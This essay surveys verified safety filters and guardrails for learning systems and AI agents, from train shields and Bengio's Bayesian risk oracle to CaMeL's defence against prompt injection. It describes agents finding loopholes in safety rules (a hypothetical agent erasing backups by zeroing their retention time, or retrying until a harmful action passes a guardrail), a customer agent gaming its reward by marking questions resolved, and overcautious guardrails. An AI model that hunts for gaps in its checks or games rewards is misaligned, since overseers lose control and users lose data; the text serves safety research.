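A list of models works well for a few distinct possibilities, but braking strength can have any value in a range, and noisy sensors can make a correct model look wrong. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng and colleagues prove safety in advance for every possible set of bounds on the unknown quantities. The shield then tightens the bounds as measurements come in.

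One of their examples is a train whose actual acceleration is θu + φ when the driver requests u. Neither θ nor φ is known exactly. If the strongest braking request is B, the shield can rely on a braking rate of

(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ).

Suppose B is 2 metres per second squared, θ is at least 0.5 and φ is at most 0.2. The guaranteed braking rate is then 0.8, and a train at 20 metres per second needs 250 metres to stop. If measurements show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ is at most 0.1, the rate rises to 1.7 and the distance falls to about 118 metres. The proof requires that any state counted as safe still counts as safe when the bounds tighten.

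The shield limits the total probability that its bounds are wrong, and each new bound it calculates from noisy data uses up part of that allowance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the shield accepts an error probability of one in 10 million, it must add about 0.52 to a single measurement. Averaging 25 measurements reduces this margin to about 0.10. But older measurements come from other places on the track, where the slope may be different, so including more of them can make the result less precise. A learner can choose which measurements to combine and when to calculate a new bound.

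That learner must not see the measured values before it decides, because it could then keep only the ones that make the brakes look strong. If each of 100 independent bounds has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 63 per cent, and the most favourable bound is the most likely to be wrong. For a similar reason, the shield must not reuse a measurement in a later control period.

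Feng and colleagues compared shields with tightening bounds, shields with fixed bounds and no shield. The table shows average returns after training.

| Task | No shield | Fixed bounds | Tightening bounds | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hilly circuit | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train, irregular tracks and precise sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train, regular tracks and noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
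| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

No shielded learner crashed, either in training or afterwards, and the shield added at most 15 per cent to the computing time in training. Fixed bounds reduced the return by about a third or more, and tightening them recovered over half of that loss on every task. So once the system has taken some measurements, it can regain much of the performance lost to a cautious proof.

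The framework still relies on assumptions that someone must get right in advance. For the train on unknown slopes, these include the distribution of the sensor noise and a limit on how quickly the slope changes along the track. If the slope changes faster than that, the calculated bound can be too optimistic, and the stated error probability no longer holds. The allowed failure probability also accumulates over training. Most of the tasks allowed one in 10 million per episode, which adds up to as much as 1 in 2,500 over 4,000 episodes.

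### When the filter cannot see the true state

A safety check requires the positions and speeds of nearby objects, but a camera provides only pixels. Hunt and colleagues' filtered learners took no unsafe actions in training, but the proof covered only the positions an object detector reported, so the result depended on the detector being correct.

If a detector's errors have a known limit, the filter can allow for them. At an approach speed of 2, the follower may close the gap from a distance of 5. If the measured gap could be wrong by 1, the filter must require a measured gap of 6. If the measured speed could also be wrong by 1, the required gap rises to about 8.1. Small errors in speed add a lot to the required gap because the stopping distance depends on the square of the speed.

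No such margin helps if the detector misses the other car completely. If it misses the car in one frame in 1,000, independently of the others, and processes ten frames per second, there is a 45 per cent chance that it will miss the car at least once in a minute. One miss may be harmless if the system stores the car's last position, but glare or fog can hide a car for many frames in a row.

Some researchers estimate safety directly from images, without a detector. *V-MORALS* (2026) notes that earlier reachability and shielding methods assume a state with few variables. It instead uses a network to learn a compressed description of the images. A result about that description implies nothing definite about distances on the road until someone shows how the two correspond.

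Even a perfect detector can't report what is out of view. A filter can deal with this by considering every state that fits the observations so far and permitting only actions that are safe in all of them, which is the same rule as for several models. In Feng and colleagues' river task, a robot must find a bridge at night, and it can see the bridge only from nearby with its lamp on. Until then, the bridge could be anywhere along the bank, so crossing is nowhere provably safe. With fixed bounds, the robot failed to learn the task. With bounds that tightened, it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. (Feng and colleagues write that the unshielded robot frequently fell in even after training, but their table gives an average of only 0.7 crashes in the final test.)

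In the aircraft task, the hidden fact is whether the intruder is also following collision-avoidance rules. The shield has to treat the intruder as hostile until its movements show that it is following them. The aircraft can then use a gentler manoeuvre.

### Testing a verified set on a real task

Wider error bounds make a model more likely to cover what really happens, but they also shrink the verified set. A convincing test would therefore fix the bounds in advance, then measure both soundness and usefulness with the same verified set.

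To test soundness, engineers could run the model monitor on the real machine and count how often it fails. If it never fails in n independent periods, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million takes 3 million periods, or about 35 days of driving at one period per second. Consecutive periods resemble each other and so are not independent, which means the test would need more of them. It should include the conditions in which the model is most likely to be wrong, such as worn brakes and wet roads. It also needs an independent measurement of the true state, because a faulty sensor can report false positions that fit the model.

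To test whether the safe set is large enough, engineers could record every action the filter blocks and replay it in a detailed simulator, followed by the best available emergency manoeuvre. This would show how many of the blocked actions were harmless. Retraining in the simulator with the harmless actions allowed would then show how much the filter had reduced the return.

Feng and colleagues come closest to the second test, since they measured how much return their shields gained from tighter bounds. But they ran their experiments in simulations that matched the assumptions of their proofs. The results show that a verified set can be large enough for a task, but not that the same set would be sound on a real train.

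## Can a safe set be specified for general-purpose AI systems?

The cruise control example has only three actions and a one-line definition of failure. A general-purpose AI system writes sentences, runs code and calls tools such as an email program. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ messages of 20 words, which is too many for a filter to list the permitted ones, so it can only check each message the system proposes.

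It is also unclear what the filter should check for. A dose of medicine that is right for an adult can kill a child. Deleting a folder is routine, but disastrous unless a copy exists. Actions that are harmless on their own can also do harm in combination. For example, an agent that is allowed to read confidential files and send email could leak the files by doing one after the other. The filter therefore needs a record of the agent's past actions, and often facts about people that aren't stored on any computer.

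*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on almost anything, so a formal definition of harm would need a very detailed model of the world. Engineers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also measure something that usually accompanies harm, such as complaints, but that link may break once a system optimises against the measure. For example, a chatbot can reduce complaints by making it hard to complain.

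### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless argue that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees, because tests alone can't provide them. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. The paper compares this with early bridge building, when about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

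Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with three components: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. The cruise control is a small example, with equations of motion as the world model, r ≥ 0 as the specification and a proof checker as the verifier.

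Each component can be more or less rigorous. The least rigorous specification is an English sentence that another AI system interprets. Handwritten formal rules for limited properties are more rigorous, and the most rigorous specification is a complete account of everything people might want in every context. Engineers can start with the limited properties. One of the paper's examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

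The paper suggests handling human behaviour by listing what a person might do, without probabilities, and proving that the specification holds for every item on the list. This approach worked for the flows in the water tank. But someone who receives an email may do almost anything with it, and if the list covers all those possibilities, few emails will be provably safe.

A guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million.

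Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. If it can predict the world that well, they argue, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a good reply to the claim that no such model can exist, but it doesn't show that people could inspect one. The dangerous system also has an easier job than a verifier, because it only needs to predict the results of the plan it picks, while a verifier has to cover every action it permits.

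### Rejecting actions that are too risky

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops a guardrail for when nobody knows which world model is right. The guardrail keeps many theories of the world and gives each a posterior probability, based on how plausible the theory was at the outset and how well it predicted the data. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

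Suppose an agent tries to run a clean-up script, and the guardrail rejects any action with more than a 10 per cent chance of harm.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm under the theory |
|---|---|---|
| The script deletes only temporary files | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| It sometimes deletes a file in use | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| It follows links into other folders | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The average risk, weighted by the posterior probabilities, is 4.6 per cent, so a guardrail based on the average would permit the script, which would be a bad mistake if the third theory is true.

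The paper's first bound uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and chance of harm. Here that is the third theory, with 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, so the guardrail estimates the risk at 60 per cent and rejects the script. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough independent observations the true risk is never above this estimate, but the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

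An agent's observations are not independent, because what it sees depends on what it did before. A second bound covers this case. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk predicted by any theory it kept. With α = 0.04, it keeps all three theories and rejects the script. With α = 0.1, it drops the third theory, takes the risk to be 5 per cent and permits the script.

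The theorem for the second bound says that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the estimate, at any time and for any action. If there are a million theories, all equally plausible at the start, then 95 per cent confidence requires α to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸. A theory with a posterior probability of one in 10 million could then veto an action.

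The result assumes that the true theory is on the list and that the guardrail calculates the posterior probabilities exactly. Nobody has to write down a definition of harm, but the data must carry information about harm, and the paper leaves open how to produce such data. The limit also applies to each action separately. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions, each with a 10 per cent risk, together carry a 93 per cent chance of harm.

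Data on harm can be misleading if someone tampers with the alarm that registers it. Suppose the alarm registers every harm under one theory, but only until someone tampers with it under another. Both theories predict the same observations while the alarm works, so no amount of data from that period can distinguish them. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories under consideration, so it can block the first tampering attempt if tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

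### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either on or off, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its paying features that are on, and each payout varies randomly around that average. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of a typical machine's best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The team ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each setting.

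When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, so rewards rose but explosions became frequent. With a risk limit of 10 per cent, the early explosions eventually reduced the reward as well. For values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one based on the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

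There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. At values that small, the guardrail blocked nearly everything. The settings that left the agent some choice of actions had no useful guarantee, and when α was large the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms with a 50 per cent chance of exploding. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems.

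### Where the two programmes stand in 2026

Dalrymple was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified gatekeepers. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop specialised machine learning for this purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

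The programme's current director describes the new plan in Ammann (2026), *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million set aside for machine learning has gone to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs, and the first applications are in cybersecurity. The programme, which ends in late 2027, concentrates on making society more resilient because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

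Neither document gives the difficulty of specifying harm as a reason for the change. But in software security, people can state many requirements exactly, and verified components have withstood sustained attack. Ammann also observes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people must examine these carefully.

Bengio continues his work at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025. It plans to build Scientist AI, a predictor that estimates probabilities and has no goals. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate how much an output adds to the risk of harm, compared with giving no output. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) measure this added risk in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* as the increase in the log-odds of harm, where the odds are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm.

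This measure can block a tiny absolute increase in risk while allowing a much larger one. Suppose the limit is 0.5. The guardrail withholds an output that raises the risk from one in a million to two in a million, because that adds 0.69, but it allows an output that raises the risk from 50 to 60 per cent, which adds only 0.41. A designer who cares about the absolute increase would need a further rule.

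The 2026 paper's main theorem is that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm even with its guardrail in place. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, so it has no incentive to mislead anyone, and serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk. If a disaster required 20 wrong answers and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the probability of disaster would be 10⁻²⁰. If one flaw could cause all 20 errors, that probability might be as high as 10 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on the paper's argument that training doesn't favour such coordinated errors.

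The theorem measures harm by what the predictor could infer from its data, and it doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, it doesn't cover an agent that deletes the only backup because the guardrail made one such mistake. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument doesn't by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

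LawZero has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, and plans to show its first working products in 2027. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory and think it may come too late to matter.

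### What critics of verification say

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the current state of the world, which are very hard to get. He adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point about biology, where the functions of much of our RNA are unknown. He says some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Proving that the DNA synthesiser never makes a sequence on a given list only requires comparing sequences, but proving that every other sequence is harmless would require biological knowledge that nobody has.

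Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. He expects generally capable systems to outcompete verified tools built as an alternative to them. This criticism applies less to ARIA's new plan than to its old one, because the new plan presents verified software as protection for a world with powerful AI.

A more sweeping objection comes from computability theory. Alfonseca and co-workers argue that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI system never takes an unsafe action. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, warns that many popular summaries overstate what this means. Impossibility results of this kind show that no procedure can correctly judge the safety of every possible program. A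 verifier doesn't have to, because it can reject any program it can't prove safe.

Dickson's objection is harder to answer. Measurements and margins can limit the error in a physical model, but no margin helps if the model leaves out how harm occurs.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

An omission matters more when something is searching for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, and it goes as follows:

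1. An AI system searches for the action that scores highest on its objective.
2. The best action it finds, X, turns out to be harmful, so the designers forbid X or attach a penalty to it.
3. The objective that made X attractive has not changed. Among the remaining actions, one that resembles X and lies just outside the ban is likely to score nearly as well.
4. The system chooses that action. If it is harmful too, the designers extend the ban.
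5. When the system becomes more capable, it can think of more actions, and some of them get round the extended ban.

In the article's example, an AI has the goal of making people happy and plans to give them heroin. When the programmers forbid that, it plans to give them cocaine. When they forbid all psychoactive drugs, it plans to pay people to administer the heroin. Each patch works only until another option becomes available. Similarly, when a government closes a tax loophole, accountants find another arrangement that just satisfies the letter of the law.

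The argument applies only when the system searches for whatever serves its goal, the range of possible actions is too rich for anyone to describe completely, and the designers cannot define exactly what they value. It doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, where a ban on the centre square is reliable because anyone can inspect the other eight. It also doesn't apply to the cruise control, because the proof for that system covers every state and action in the model.

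### Four actions

Suppose an agent has to reduce a company's storage bill. It first wants to delete the backups, so the engineers block every command that deletes a backup. Four actions remain:

- compress old logs, for a reward of 4;
- delete duplicate files, for a reward of 5;
- move videos to cheaper storage, for a reward of 6;
- set the time for which backups are kept to zero days, for a reward of 9.

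The last action contains no delete command, so the filter permits it. Overnight, the storage service removes all the backups.

An agent that picks at random destroys the backups a quarter of the time. One that maximises reward does so every time. Between these two are agents that choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(reward / T), where a lower "temperature" T means stronger optimisation. (The bandit agent chose in this way, with T = 2.)

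| How the agent chooses | Chance of destroying the backups | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25% | 6.0 |
| T = 5 | 42% | 6.8 |
| T = 2 | 69% | 7.9 |
| T = 1 | 93% | 8.8 |
| Always the highest reward | 100% | 9.0 |

Suppose a filter lets through 999 harmless actions and one harmful action that has the highest reward. An agent that chooses at random would do harm once in 1,000 choices on average, but an agent that maximises reward would do harm every time. A filter can therefore look excellent in random tests and fail completely against a strong optimiser.

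The result depends on the harmful action having the highest reward. If the reward for changing the backup setting were 1 instead of 9, the maximiser would move the videos and do no harm, while the random agent would still destroy the backups a quarter of the time. Strong optimisation makes a gap in the safety rules dangerous only if exploiting the gap increases the reward. In practice it may often do so, because safety rules tend to forbid things that someone would otherwise gain by doing.

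### Permit less, or optimise less

Arbital recommends that designers permit only actions from categories they have approved, instead of permitting everything they haven't banned. A verified set works this way. If the set is sound, the strongest optimiser is also the most useful one. For example, if the engineers can prove only the first three actions safe, the maximiser moves the videos, earns 6 and does no harm, while the random agent averages 5.

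But the proof has to cover the right property. The fourth action satisfies the specification "The agent issues no command that deletes a backup", so a verifier would correctly certify it. The verifier would reject the same action under the specification "Every backup that exists today will still exist in 30 days", as long as the world model describes what the storage service does when the setting changes. An omission in the specification or the world model can therefore let a harmful action onto the list of approved actions. The list does protect against actions nobody thought of, unless the specification is too weak to exclude them.

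The other reply is to optimise less strongly. In the table, a higher temperature reduces the harm, though never below the random agent's 25 per cent. This works better when harmful actions are rare. With 1,000 permitted actions, an agent that picks at random from the best 100 destroys the backups 1 per cent of the time and still earns more than one that picks at random from all 1,000. But over 100 decisions, the chance of destroying them at least once is 63 per cent.

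A commenter on Arbital's article objects that the argument mainly counts against one hopeless design, a system that maximises a crude goal minus a list of exceptions. He writes that nobody sensible would build such a system and that other designs need not have the problem. The reply is that advanced systems of other designs will probably also end up maximising something over a rich range of options.

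LawZero's predictor is meant to avoid this because it is not trained to bring about any outcome. The agent whose actions it checks may still be a strong optimiser. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one in 1,000 harmful proposals, and the agent may revise a rejected proposal and try again. If the errors are independent, 5,000 attempts give the agent a 99 per cent chance of getting a harmful action through. Bengio and colleagues ended their 2024 paper by asking how to make sure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

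### A sound set with the wrong goal

A filter that lets harm through is a different problem from a learner that pursues the wrong objective inside a sound set. Suppose an agent is meant to answer customers' questions but earns a reward for each one it marks as resolved, so it marks them all as resolved without answering any. It breaks no safety rule, and nobody loses data or money, but the agent is useless in the same way as the follower that always opens the gap.

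The two problems show up differently and need different repairs. A hole in the set appears as harm that passed every check, and the engineers have to correct the specification, the world model or the verifier. A wrong objective appears as a high reward and dissatisfied customers. More safety rules won't help, because the engineers have to change the reward. (A misjudged penalty for harm belongs with the second problem.)

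In a general-purpose system, a wrong objective can make an error in the safe set more dangerous. A sound set limits the damage a wrong objective can do, but if the set includes an action it should have excluded, the objective may give the agent a reason to take that action.

### Rules for tool calls

Rules about an agent's tool calls are easier to state than rules about harm in general. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and what to do if they hold, such as stopping the action or asking the user. In tests, the rules prevented unsafe executions in over 90 per cent of cases with code-writing agents and eliminated all hazardous actions by household robots.

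Those results come from enforcing rules that someone had already written. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the household robots, those rules caught 71 per cent of the risky cases, and 96 per cent of the actions they flagged were risky. Ordinary software enforced the rules, but the other 29 per cent of risky cases fell outside them. The tests didn't include an agent trained to look for gaps in the rules.

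*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) addresses one well-defined threat, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. In the paper's system, CaMeL, one language model turns the user's request into a short program before seeing any outside data. A second model reads the documents but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a written policy before every tool call.

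Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to Bob at the address in some meeting notes, but an attacker has changed that address. A policy can require that the recipient already has access to the report or that the user confirms. The interpreter enforces this policy regardless of what the models output. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with this protection, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system.

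The guarantee covers the flow of data and the conditions on tool calls, but not whether the second model understood the notes correctly. If the notes contain two addresses for Bob, both with access to the report, the model may pick the wrong one without violating any policy. An injected sentence can also make a summary misleading even when data flows only where the policies allow. A model or a person still has to judge harm that depends on what a text means.

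### Results that would change minds

Sceptics would have reason to reconsider if a guardrail withstood an agent trained to defeat it. The designers would fix the specification in advance, and a separate team would reward the agent for causing harm that the guardrail failed to block. The team could allow 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts per task and record how often harm occurs, using judges who don't rely on the guardrail's definition of harm. If the rate stayed below the stated limit at every number of attempts, the nearest unblocked strategy would be much less of a worry for that kind of task. The guardrail would also have to let the agent do most of its work, because a guardrail that blocked every action would also pass the test.

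Supporters should become more doubtful if the harm rate kept rising with the number of attempts and each correction to the specification only moved the harm to a neighbouring action. It would count against probabilistic guardrails if every setting strict enough for a guarantee blocked nearly everything on realistic tasks, as happened with the bandit. A guardrail that kept both its guarantee and most of the reward on such a task would be evidence in favour of the approach.
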